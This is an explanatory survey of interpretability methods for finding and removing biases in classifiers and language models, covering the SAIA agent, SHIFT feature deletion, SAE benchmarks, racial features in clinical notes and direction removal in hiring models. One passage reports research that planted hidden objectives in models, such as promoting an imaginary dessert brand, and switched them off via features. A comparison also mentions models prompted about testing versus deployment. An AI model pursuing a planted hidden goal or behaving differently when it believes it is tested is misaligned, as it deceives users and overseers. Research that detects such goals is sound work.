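Three of the researchers who developed MAIA helped develop a successor that works only on whole classifiers. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes this successor, SAIA, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools similar to MAIA's. The user names a concept, such as "suit", and SAIA looks for other attributes that raise or lower the classifier's score for it.

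SAIA begins like MAIA, with hypotheses and experiments. Its main addition is a test of the conclusion it reaches. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 contain the object. If the scores of the two groups aren't far enough apart, SAIA gets the pictures and scores back and starts another round.

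In one example, SAIA concludes that a suit detector relies on corporate settings. But some of the new pictures of suits in offices get low scores, and some of the pictures of suits elsewhere get high ones. SAIA runs more experiments and concludes that the detector relies on the wearer being a man, which the next set of pictures confirms. Most runs ended after two to four rounds. A run of ten rounds, the maximum, cost about $3.

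This check is essentially the image test that Rott Shaham and colleagues used to grade descriptions of neurons. SAIA runs the test before finalizing its answer, so it can still revise the answer if the test fails.

### A benchmark of 130 models

SAIA's developers also addressed the lack of known answers. They built 130 models with 18 types of reliance, including colours, materials, settings, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines two existing detectors, one for the object and one for the attribute. For a bird detector that relies on beaches,

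score = O(x) if the picture x shows a bird on a beach

score = (1 − α) · O(x) if it shows a bird somewhere else

Here O(x) is the object detector's score and α sets the strength of the reliance. If there is no bird, the model returns a random number between 0 and 0.1. With α = 0.9, a bird that would score 0.8 on a beach scores 0.08 elsewhere, which is within the range for pictures without a bird. With α = 0.5, the same bird scores 0.4 elsewhere.

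To grade a conclusion, the researchers generated another 20 pictures and calculated a predictiveness score:

predictiveness = pictures correctly predicted as high or low / 20

SAIA's scores rose over successive rounds and finished well above those of a MAIA-style agent with the same language model and tools. They were also higher than the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the gain.

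The predictiveness score favours SAIA somewhat, because SAIA revises its conclusions until they pass almost the same test. In a separate comparison that avoids this problem, GPT-4 was given the true reliance and two descriptions, and chose the description closer in meaning to the true reliance. With α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's description over those of the MAIA-style agent, a MILAN-style method and the ten-run ensemble in 59 to 62% of comparisons, a modest improvement over the 50% that would mean no difference.

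SAIA did worse when a model relied on demographic attributes in unusual ways. The benchmark includes an apron detector that gives higher scores when the wearer is a woman, in line with a stereotype, and another that gives higher scores when the wearer is a man. SAIA's conclusions were less predictive for models that went against stereotypes, although further rounds still helped. Its developers think the language model's learned associations limited the hypotheses it considered. The image generator had similar associations, and almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". This weakness matters for discovery because people are more likely to have thought of the stereotyped biases already.

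The injected effects are also much larger than the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Even the weaker setting halves a model's score. An agent that compares 20 pictures could detect a drop that large and still miss an effect of a few points.

### Models that rely on two attributes

The developers built ten more models with two reliances each. Five gave a full score only if both attributes were present, for example a wooden bench on a beach, while the other five did so if either was present. The table shows how many reliances each agent found.

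| Agent and type of model | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA, both attributes needed | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| SAIA, both attributes needed | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| MAIA, either attribute enough | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| SAIA, either attribute enough | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Each row covers only five models, so 80% means four models and 20% means one. The contrast in the first two rows is still striking. If a model needs both attributes and the agent has found only "wooden", some of the pictures the agent expects to score high will show wooden benches in parks, and the agent can tell from their low scores that it has missed something.

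An incomplete conclusion is harder to catch when either attribute is enough. Suppose SAIA again concludes only "wooden". All ten pictures of wooden benches score high, as predicted, and the ten pictures of other benches score low unless one happens to be on a beach. If one is, the conclusion still predicts 19 of the 20 pictures correctly and gets 0.95, although it describes only half of the model's rule. The neuron that responded to trains and dogs raised the same difficulty. In both cases, finding the omission depends on someone thinking of the missing alternative.

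SAIA concluded that the bench detector that accepted wood or a beach preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so this description might predict many scores fairly well. But an engineer who used the description to fix the detector would collect the wrong pictures.

### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA's developers then ran it on CLIP and on YOLOv8, a detector they tested for use in autonomous driving. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also found that crosswalks help YOLOv8 detect pedestrians, and that YOLOv8 favours cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

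To check these conclusions outside generated pictures, the developers selected real photographs with and without each attribute. The table shows the average scores.

| Model and concept | Generated: with / without | Real: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
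| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Generated pictures were useful for finding these five effects but unreliable for estimating their size. All five have the same direction in real photographs, but the CLIP effects are smaller there, and the one for wine glasses nearly disappears. The YOLOv8 effects are larger, and the difference for cyclists is five times as large as in the generated pictures.

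The real photographs with and without an attribute may differ in other ways that affect the score, as with the otters on land. This is less of a problem when SAIA edits a single generated picture, but its final check compares different pictures too.

Even a correct finding with a high predictiveness score leaves out how often the bias matters. SAIA's developers say that its purpose is to surface reliances, not to assess whether they are harmful. For a pedestrian detector, the overall harm depends on

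missed detections due to the reliance = share of pedestrians away from crosswalks × (detection rate at crosswalks − detection rate elsewhere)

if the pedestrians are otherwise alike. Suppose the detector finds 95% of pedestrians at crosswalks and 75% of the others. If 2% of the pedestrians that a car meets are away from crosswalks, the reliance costs 0.4 percentage points of detections. If half of them are, it costs 10 points. SAIA tests equal numbers of pictures with and without the attribute, so its result would be the same in both cities.

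The detection rates are also missing. As in the invented loan model, a change in the score matters only if it moves the score across a threshold, here the one for reporting a pedestrian. To measure the harm, an auditor would need a representative sample of street scenes and the threshold the car uses.

### What carried over from neurons to classifiers

The experimental method carried over almost unchanged. Both agents generate and edit images, measure a neuron's activation or a classifier's score, and test whether a description predicts that value on new images.

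Knowledge about individual neurons did not carry over in the same way. SAIA is a black-box method that needs only a model's scores on images, so its findings on CLIP and YOLOv8 didn't depend on descriptions of neurons. Judgements about single neurons led to a measured change in the whole classifier's behaviour only in the Spawrious task, where the researchers used them to repair a type of shortcut they already knew about.

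Giving an agent more freedom to experiment doesn't always help. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what parts of language models do in six tasks that people had already analysed. The agent made about 14 tool calls for each part, but it agreed with the published explanations about as often as a simpler system that read a fixed set of results once.

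That comparison is flawed because Claude had memorised at least one of the published analyses, including the role of particular parts of the network. Memory can't fully explain the two systems' performance, since both did much worse when Haklay and colleagues scrambled most of the experimental results. But the same problem could affect bias searches, where an agent that reports a well-known shortcut in an ImageNet classifier may be repeating its training data. SAIA's unusual demographic models help guard against this because an agent can't guess their biases from familiar stereotypes. SAIA's lower scores on those models may be a better guide to how well it would find something new.

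Researchers still use MAIA to describe individual parts of networks. In *AnyBottle* (2026), MAIA names features from a sparse autoencoder, with instructions to treat the top images as the main evidence and to generate very few new ones. This saves time but removes much of the experimentation that distinguished MAIA from MILAN.

The two agents could complement each other in a way neither study tried. SAIA might find that a detector relies on crosswalks, and MAIA could then test which neurons respond to them. Engineers could then remove those neurons and retest the detector on real street scenes.

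## Removing gender and race bias by deleting features

MAIA's selection of neurons made a dog classifier less dependent on backgrounds, but its instructions had already identified backgrounds as a possible problem. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried a similar repair on a language model, but a person judged SAE features instead of MAIA selecting neurons. They designed their method, SHIFT, to remove a classifier's reliance on an attribute even if nobody knows in advance what the attribute is.

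### A classifier that confused gender with profession

The task was to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies, using a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender or profession. Most methods for removing a shortcut need some labelled examples that break the pattern, such as male nurses, and here there were none.

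Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of the model. They then estimated how much the classifier's error on the training data would change if they deleted each feature:

estimated effect = (0 − fᵢ) · ∂m/∂fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, m is the error, and ∂m/∂fᵢ is the gradient, or how fast the error changes with the activation. The gradient can vary between the real activation and zero, so they averaged it over ten points in that range. Only 67 features had a large enough effect to examine.

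For each of the 67 features, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they deleted it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including features that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero, and in one version they also trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

The table shows the results on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. An ideal classifier would have a gender accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

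| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

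The concept bottleneck is an existing method that classifies a text only by its similarity to a list of named concepts.

Half the people in the balanced set fit the training pattern. For them, a correct answer on profession is also correct on gender, while for everyone else it is wrong on gender. It follows that

accuracy on people who fit the pattern = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50

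accuracy on everyone else = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50

The original classifier was therefore right about 99.3% of male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. Deleting features with SHIFT lowered the first figure to 92.5% and raised the second to 84.5%.

The bias was spread over dozens of features, as in the 20-unit version of the loan model, but SHIFT still worked because the researchers could recognise most of them and delete them all at once. They couldn't do the same with neurons, because almost none were interpretable. Even when they chose the neurons using balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't need, deleting 55 of them helped much less.

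Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works without knowing the unintended attribute in advance. The experiment supports only part of that claim, because they judged the features themselves and had also built the gender shortcut. Asking whether a feature is relevant to profession is broader than asking whether it concerns gender, so it could expose a shortcut that nobody expected. But a better test would have used an inspector who didn't know about the gender imbalance, as the study of 200 people and dog-breed classifiers suggests.

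### SHIFT as a benchmark for SAEs

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a score for comparing SAEs:

score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

The score is the fraction of the accuracy lost to the shortcut that deleting the features recovered. In the original experiment, SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, and deleting the 55 neurons would score 0.44.

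*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, includes a version called spurious correlation removal. It replaces the human judge with a second classifier trained to predict the unwanted attribute, and deletes the features that contribute most to that classifier. This made the test fast enough to run on more than 200 SAEs. But it needs labels for the unwanted attribute, so it can't show whether a person would have noticed the bias.

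The test is demanding because deletion removes a concept completely only if every feature that carries it is deleted. Steering is easier, since adjusting a few of those features can be enough to change the output. Karvonen and colleagues also describe feature absorption, a common way for an SAE to spread a concept across several features. For example, every pig is a mammal, so an SAE that already has a pig feature can keep fewer features active if its mammal feature stays off for pigs. Deleting the mammal feature then doesn't remove the mammal information carried by the pig feature.

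The benchmark is a poor way to rank SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested it on artificial activations built from known features. An SAE that recovered those features perfectly scored lower than 11 of the 35 ordinary SAEs. When the benchmark deleted 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin recommends avoiding it, though *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* still used it in November 2026. These problems concern the ranking of SAEs and don't cast doubt on the improvement that Marks and colleagues measured on real biographies.

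### A preference for formatted answers

Deleting features has also worked on a bias unrelated to demographics. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers by how good people would find them. Many reward models give higher scores to answers with headings, lists and bold type, even when a plainer answer is more accurate. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this bias without retraining the reward models.

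They generated 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one formatted and one not, and looked for SAE features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They deleted the top ten. The table shows how often the reward models then preferred the correct answer to a wrong one, averaged over six models.

| Method | Correct answer better formatted | Same formatting | Wrong answer better formatted |
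|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features deleted | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 points in the hardest case and fell by 5.1 points in the easiest, where the preference for formatting had been helping. If formatting had no influence, accuracy should be about equal in the two cases. The gap between them shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so roughly 70% of it remained. Some of the remaining gap may come from other style differences, such as length.

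The researchers chose these features by comparing pairs, without needing descriptions. One feature fired on the double asterisks that mark bold text, but its automatic description was about sections that highlight the key features of an item. Someone searching the descriptions for "bold type" would probably have missed it.

Most of the formatting features were in the network's first few layers, where models process simple patterns in the text. An asterisk is easy to locate, and its presence doesn't depend on the rest of the answer, but a patient's race can be harder to separate from the rest of the text.

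### A feature for race in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race-related features in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They ran hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, through each model and trained a simple classifier to predict from the SAE features whether the patient was Black or white.

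The existing feature descriptions were based on general text, and some were misleading when applied to clinical notes. For example, a feature described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired on heart valve replacements. Another, described as being about highway development, fired on "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new descriptions based on the notes.

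In both models, the feature that best predicted race had a description about African-American identity. For a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one white patient, this feature was more active on the Black patient's note 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one; chance would be 50%. It fired on words such as "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour. It also fired on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police.

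A short description such as "African-American identity" would have left out these associations. The researchers found them by reading the clinical text that activated the feature. This is a success for studying single units, since the researchers hadn't named cocaine or incarceration beforehand, although they had decided to look for race.

To test whether the African-American feature affected the output, the researchers raised its activation while the model read 500 summaries of hospital stays. The model had to state the patient's race and answer whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for white identity changed the share by −1 and 9 percentage points, respectively. After the researchers raised the African-American feature, none of the models' explanations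 mentioned race as a reason.

These numbers don't measure how a patient's race normally affects the answer. Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to raise the feature by looking for a setting that produced many "yes" answers without making the text unnatural. The feature also responds to violence and arrest, so raising it may have added those ideas as well as race. In a later experiment, they tested the model's bias more cleanly by stating a race in otherwise identical notes.

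### Invented patients and realistic notes

Ahsan and Wallace then tried deleting the feature. They first had the models write 500 short descriptions of imaginary patients with each condition and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared deletion with a prompt that told the model to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes.

| Condition and model | Original | Prompt | Feature deleted |
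|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Deletion lowered the share by 34 percentage points on average, about twice as much as the prompt did. But a feature for African-American identity presumably helps the model write the words "African-American", so deleting it could make Black patients rarer in any story. That would lower the share even if the model still associated Black patients with cocaine. Repeating the test on a condition with no racial association would help show whether deletion weakened the association or only made Black patients rarer in general.

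The more realistic tasks used summaries of real hospital stays and written cases about pain. The models had to judge whether a patient was at risk of a condition or should get pain medication, and the researchers changed only the stated race. They measured the model's preference as the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", before the model converts these scores (logits) into probabilities. The racial bias is then

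gap = preference when the patient is Black − preference when the patient is white

All five combinations of task and model had a statistically significant gap. The gap was 0.15 for cocaine abuse and 0.51 for uterine fibroids. If a model gave a 50% probability of "yes" for a white patient, these gaps would raise the probability for a Black patient to about 54% and 62%. On the pain task, the smaller model favoured medication for Black patients and the larger one favoured it for white patients.

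This time the researchers deleted every feature they found with a race-related description, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The preference for "yes" or "no" changed by at most 2.9%. That figure measures the change in overall preference on a note, not the reduction in bias. The gap between Black and white patients fell by 0.05 (about a tenth) for uterine fibroids and by 0.03 (about a sixth) for gestational hypertension. It didn't change in the other three cases.

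Prompting the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases. On cocaine abuse, the prompt overcorrected, and the model leaned towards "yes" for white patients. Prompting took less effort than deleting features and was mostly more effective, but its effects also needed checking.

### Why deletion failed on the clinical tasks

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models represent race in a few places during simple tasks, but that in realistic tasks race is more spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. Their measurements fit this explanation. The largest estimated effect of any single race feature was about 0.07, and deleting race features in five layers at once didn't help.

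Chanin's measurements on the smaller Gemma model also suggest that the unwanted attribute isn't confined to a few features in one of its middle layers. On average, deleting ten features from that layer recovered only about 17% of the accuracy lost to a spurious correlation, and deleting 500 recovered about 35%. Chanin doesn't trust this test for comparing SAEs, so the exact figures deserve caution.

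The choice of features may matter just as much. Marks and colleagues started with the features that most affected the classifier's decisions and deleted every one that seemed irrelevant to profession. Ahsan and Wallace selected only the features whose descriptions mentioned race or ethnicity. Their method would miss a feature described as "drug use" that became slightly more active whenever the patient was Black, even if it caused most of the bias.

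Ahsan and Wallace could not simply delete the feature either, because a model needs to recognise drug use to judge whether a patient is at risk of cocaine abuse. A feature for women's biographies, by contrast, has no legitimate use in telling nurses from professors. Ahsan and Wallace acknowledge the difficulty and point out that interpretability is much less useful if someone must still work out whether a clinical feature is a proxy for race.

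Another difference is that Marks and colleagues could delete features in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace mostly worked in one. Ahsan and Wallace also used SAEs trained on the original Gemma models to study versions that had since been trained further as assistants. When Sun and colleagues studied reward models, which had also been trained further, SAEs from the original model reconstructed their activations well only in the first ten layers. Ahsan and Wallace worked in the middle layers, so their SAEs may have missed some of what the assistant versions had learned. The existing experiments can't separate these causes from a truly scattered representation.

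### Removing a direction without describing features

If an attribute changes many features a little, engineers can remove the combined change without identifying the features. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in hiring. They ran a set of artificial decision questions through four open models and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages for, say, Black and white people gives a direction in each layer. They scaled this direction to allow for some neurons varying more than others, and then changed every activation v to

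v′ = v − (v·u − b) · u

Here u is the unit vector along the direction, v·u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black candidates average 4 along the direction and white candidates average 2, the edit moves every candidate to 3. The part of the activation at right angles to the direction stays the same.

Suppose that stating a candidate's race changes 100 features slightly and each causes 1% of the bias. Deleting seven of these features would remove 7% of the bias. The difference between the group averages includes all 100 changes, so removing that one direction could remove nearly all of the bias, even if no feature's description mentioned race.

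Karvonen and Marks tested the edit in hiring scenarios with company details and strict selection, where four anti-bias prompts had failed to prevent bias. The edit reduced differences in interview rates from up to 11 percentage points to below 2.5 in every case, and typically below 1.

The edit also worked when a résumé gave only an indirect sign of race. The researchers added alumni network memberships to résumés, from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit mostly removed this preference, even though the researchers had computed the directions from data that mentioned no colleges. A college can signal things other than race, but this is good evidence that the direction represents more than a list of names.

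Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. The invented loan model with 20 units is an extreme case, because its direction for religion is the same as its direction for creditworthiness. Removing that direction would remove the bias by giving every applicant the same score. Subtracting 0.05 from each unit only for applicants who state a religion would solve the problem, but requires knowing which applicants do.

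Real models have thousands of neurons per layer, so two directions are less likely to coincide. Karvonen and Marks measured fairly small side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 2 27B, by 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

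Sun and colleagues also tried using a direction, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers, but this left reward models close to guessing (last row of their table). They conclude that SAEs are necessary. However, they subtracted the same amount from every answer, including plain ones. In a purely linear model, this wouldn't change which of two answers scored higher. In two of the six real models, it reversed the preference, making them strongly favour plain text. Karvonen and Marks instead move each activation to a fixed midpoint, because they found that setting the direction to zero badly damaged the Gemma 3 models. The failure of simple subtraction therefore isn't good evidence against removing directions in general.

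None of these studies tested both methods on the same demographic bias, so we don't know whether removing a direction would have worked on the clinical notes. Removing a direction also can't discover a bias by itself, because someone has to choose the groups to compare. A black-box audit could provide those groups. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues used pairs of formal and casual loan applications to find a preference for formal writing, and the same pairs could be used to compute a direction for formality. An auditor could then try to remove the bias without describing individual units.

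### Side effects of raising features

Engineers could also try to reduce bias by amplifying a feature that seems to oppose it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used multiple-choice questions to test 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Within a moderate range of steering strengths, the model kept most of its general knowledge. Beyond that range, its accuracy fell sharply, and in some cases the model became unusable.

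One feature's label, "Gender bias awareness", described only the text that activated it, which was discussions of gender bias. Raising the feature from the lowest to the highest setting in the moderate range increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, although the label might suggest the opposite effect. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age.

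A feature for anti-abortion views had a similar side effect. Raising it increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while raising a feature about immigration increased that share by only 3.9%. An engineer who tested only answers about abortion would have missed this.

Two features were more useful. Raising "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of one test. At the top of the moderate range, raising "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, but the overall bias score by only about 3%. The researchers warn that their estimates are noisy. In a limited comparison, they also found that ordinary prompts affected the intended topics about as much as steering did, and other topics about as little.

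### Information that a model doesn't use

Before removing an attribute from a model, an auditor should check whether it affects the decisions. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) studied this question in two systems that grade the spoken English of language learners. One uses a transcript, and the other also processes the sound.

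They used a version of TCAV, in which a linear classifier finds a direction for each attribute, such as having Dutch as a first language. The classifier's accuracy shows whether the information is present. They then compared the attribute's direction with the gradient, the direction that would raise the predicted grade fastest:

sensitivity = average of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two directions)

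A value of 1 means the directions are at right angles, so moving along the attribute's direction barely affects the grade. A value below 1 means the attribute tends to raise the grade, and a value above 1 means it tends to lower it.

In one layer of the system that uses sound, the classifier recognised a speaker's gender with 85% accuracy, but the sensitivity was 1.02, so the system contained the information but hardly used it. In the last hidden layer of the transcript system, the sensitivity for Dutch speakers was 0.52, a strong tendency to raise the grade. This doesn't prove the system was unfair, because human examiners had also graded Dutch speakers 0.82 points higher on a scale from 0 to 6, and the system may have been responding to better English.

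Labroo and colleagues then trained SAEs on the same layers, hoping that separating the activations into features would give cleaner directions. The attributes became easier to detect, but the value for Dutch speakers in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.92, so an auditor using the SAE would have seen little sign of the influence.

Proficiency offers a partial check on whether the SAE hid a real influence or corrected an exaggerated one, since proficiency should affect the grade. For speakers above the lowest levels of English, the value in the same layer rose from 0.46 to 0.67, which suggests that the SAE weakened a real signal. For a higher threshold, however, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The loss for Dutch speakers was also much larger in this layer, which has only 20 neurons, than in a layer with 2,048 values, where the result stayed at 0.96.

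An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, regardless of which parts affect the grade. A direction can therefore separate Dutch speakers from others very well and still miss the part of the difference that changes their grades. Labroo and colleagues suggest training SAEs to preserve the predicted score as well.

### From a measured disparity to a shared feature

An auditor who has measured a disparity and wants to trace it to features usually has to train an SAE for the model and describe its features from scratch. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose doing most of this work once. They train a single dictionary of 65,536 features on four language models together and describe the features. To add a new model, they fit only a decoder that rebuilds its activations from the shared features:

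new model's activations = D · z + r

Here z is the list of shared feature activations, D is the new decoder, and r is the part the shared features can't reconstruct. A second, smaller task is to train an SAE on r, which gives features for the parts of the new model that the other four don't cover.

To study unequal treatment of two groups, an auditor would run pairs of prompts that differ only in the group. A shared feature is a candidate cause if it is active on these prompts, contributes strongly to the new model's activations, and changes with the gap between the model's answers. The auditor would then delete or steer the feature. If the gap shrinks and answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, the feature is probably part of the cause.

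Wu and Che haven't yet tested this on race or gender bias. They planted unusual objectives in two models, such as promoting an imaginary brand of dessert, and could switch each one off using the features learned from r. They also found features in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 related to justifying emergency powers and restrictions on the media. Steering these changed how often the model used law-and-order arguments and refused political questions, but didn't change its answers to 100 unrelated prompts.

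A demographic bias may be harder to trace this way than a planted objective. The shared features did not explain 59% of the variance in Mistral 7B's activations and 73% in Qwen 2.5's, compared with 31 to 53% for the models used to build the dictionaries. If part of a bias lies in the unexplained variance, no existing description would cover it, and the auditor would again have to interpret new features.

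## Using thousands of feature labels to compare datasets and models

So far, researchers have used SAE features to look inside the model they want to understand, but the same features can also describe text, whoever wrote it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) feed texts into a single "reader" model and record which of its features activate. To compare two chatbots, they need only the chatbots' answers, so the method also works on models whose internals are secret. Crosscoders, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, instead learn one set of features from the internal activations of both models.

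### One row per text and one column per feature

The reader model is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The company Goodfire trained its SAE on a large collection of chatbot conversations. Of the SAE's 65,536 features, 61,521 have labels. Jiang and colleagues think the others may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. A safety auditor might particularly want those features.

For each text, the researchers record every feature's highest activation on any token, which gives one row of numbers. They then replace each number with 1 if the feature was active and 0 if it wasn't. To compare two sets of texts, A and B, they calculate for each column

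difference = share of A's texts with a 1 − share of B's texts with a 1

The researchers keep up to 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring any below 3 percentage points. For each feature, a language model compares ten texts that activate it with ten that don't, and writes a new label. The model then merges overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses about how the two sets differ. Finally, another language model checks every text for the property each hypothesis describes, and the researchers use the results to recalculate the difference.

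In the following invented example, two models answer the same four questions.

| Answer | "Offers more help" | "Apologises" | "Legal advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +50 points | −25 points | +50 points |

The last column would wrongly suggest that model A gives more legal advice if the feature actually responds to cautious wording, such as "in most cases", and got its label from examples that happened to be contracts. The difference would still be real, because model A would be writing more cautiously, and it would probably appear again in a larger set of answers. But an engineer who acted on the conclusion about legal advice would change the wrong thing.

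If the judge finds legal advice in one of A's answers and one of B's, it will reject the hypothesis. That prevents a false conclusion but also discards a real difference. A new label based on these eight answers could capture the difference, which is why relabelling comes before judging.

Jiang and colleagues found an example of this when they studied how OpenAI's models changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. A feature labelled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena" appeared more and more often in answers to role-play prompts. The new label described treating objects and settings as if they were alive. They then wrote 185 new role-play prompts, and the judge confirmed that newer models did this more often.

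### Comparing chatbots

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on known differences, using film descriptions from different genres and chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. GPT-5 rated how closely the top features matched the true difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The SAE method scored 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. Giving GPT-5 both sets of texts and asking for the main difference scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the SAE had no clear advantage on these easy cases.

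They then compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. For the baselines, a language model listed the differences between the answers to each prompt, then either summarised or clustered them. The SAE hypotheses had larger differences on average. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases such as "Of course!" 51 points more often than the next model. The closest baseline hypothesis, about engaging and reassuring openings, had a difference of only 13 points. But the clustering baseline also found Grok-4's most distinctive habit, offering further help at the end of an answer, with almost the same difference (46 points).

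The SAE method processed fewer tokens to generate hypotheses, especially when researchers could reuse the same rows for several comparisons. The table shows the token counts in millions.

| Comparison | SAE | Baseline, summarising | Baseline, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against many | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A model before and after further training | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Answers with and without a prompt about testing or deployment | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

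The check on these hypotheses was fairly weak. The judge read the same answers that the hypotheses came from, and the researchers counted any difference above 1 percentage point as valid. If a fifth of answers have a property, the difference between two independent sets of 1,000 answers has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Chance could easily produce a difference above 1 point, though not one of 46 or 51 points.

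### Unexpected correlations and a learned phrase

The same rows can show which properties tend to occur together. For each pair of features i and j, Jiang and colleagues calculate the normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log( P(i and j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ) / (−log P(i and j))

Here P(i) is the share of texts in which feature i is active. The NPMI is 0 if the features occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither ever occurs without the other. If each feature is active in 1% of texts and both are active in 0.8%, they occur together 80 times as often as expected, and the NPMI is 0.91. Many strong correlations are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

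To test this, the researchers hid ten unusual texts, such as Croatian texts with many emojis or explanations of baseball in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The corresponding feature pairs appeared among the candidates. When a language model read batches of 1,000 texts with the same share of unusual ones, it detected baseball with slang in all ten batches, but Croatian with emojis in only one. However, the researchers identified the relevant feature pairs with keywords such as "slavic" and "emoji", so the test doesn't show that a person reading the list would notice them.

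In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language tended to occur with features for race, gender and religion, and a language model that read the comments confirmed most of these links. A model trained on data with such correlations could learn to treat identity words as signs of toxicity, as Wong and colleagues' toxicity detector did before it was retrained.

Jiang and colleagues traced one correlation from training data to a model's behaviour. In 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an open language model, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The examples behind this correlation were maths problems whose answers included "I hope it is correct". The model that wrote these answers had been instructed to use the phrase.

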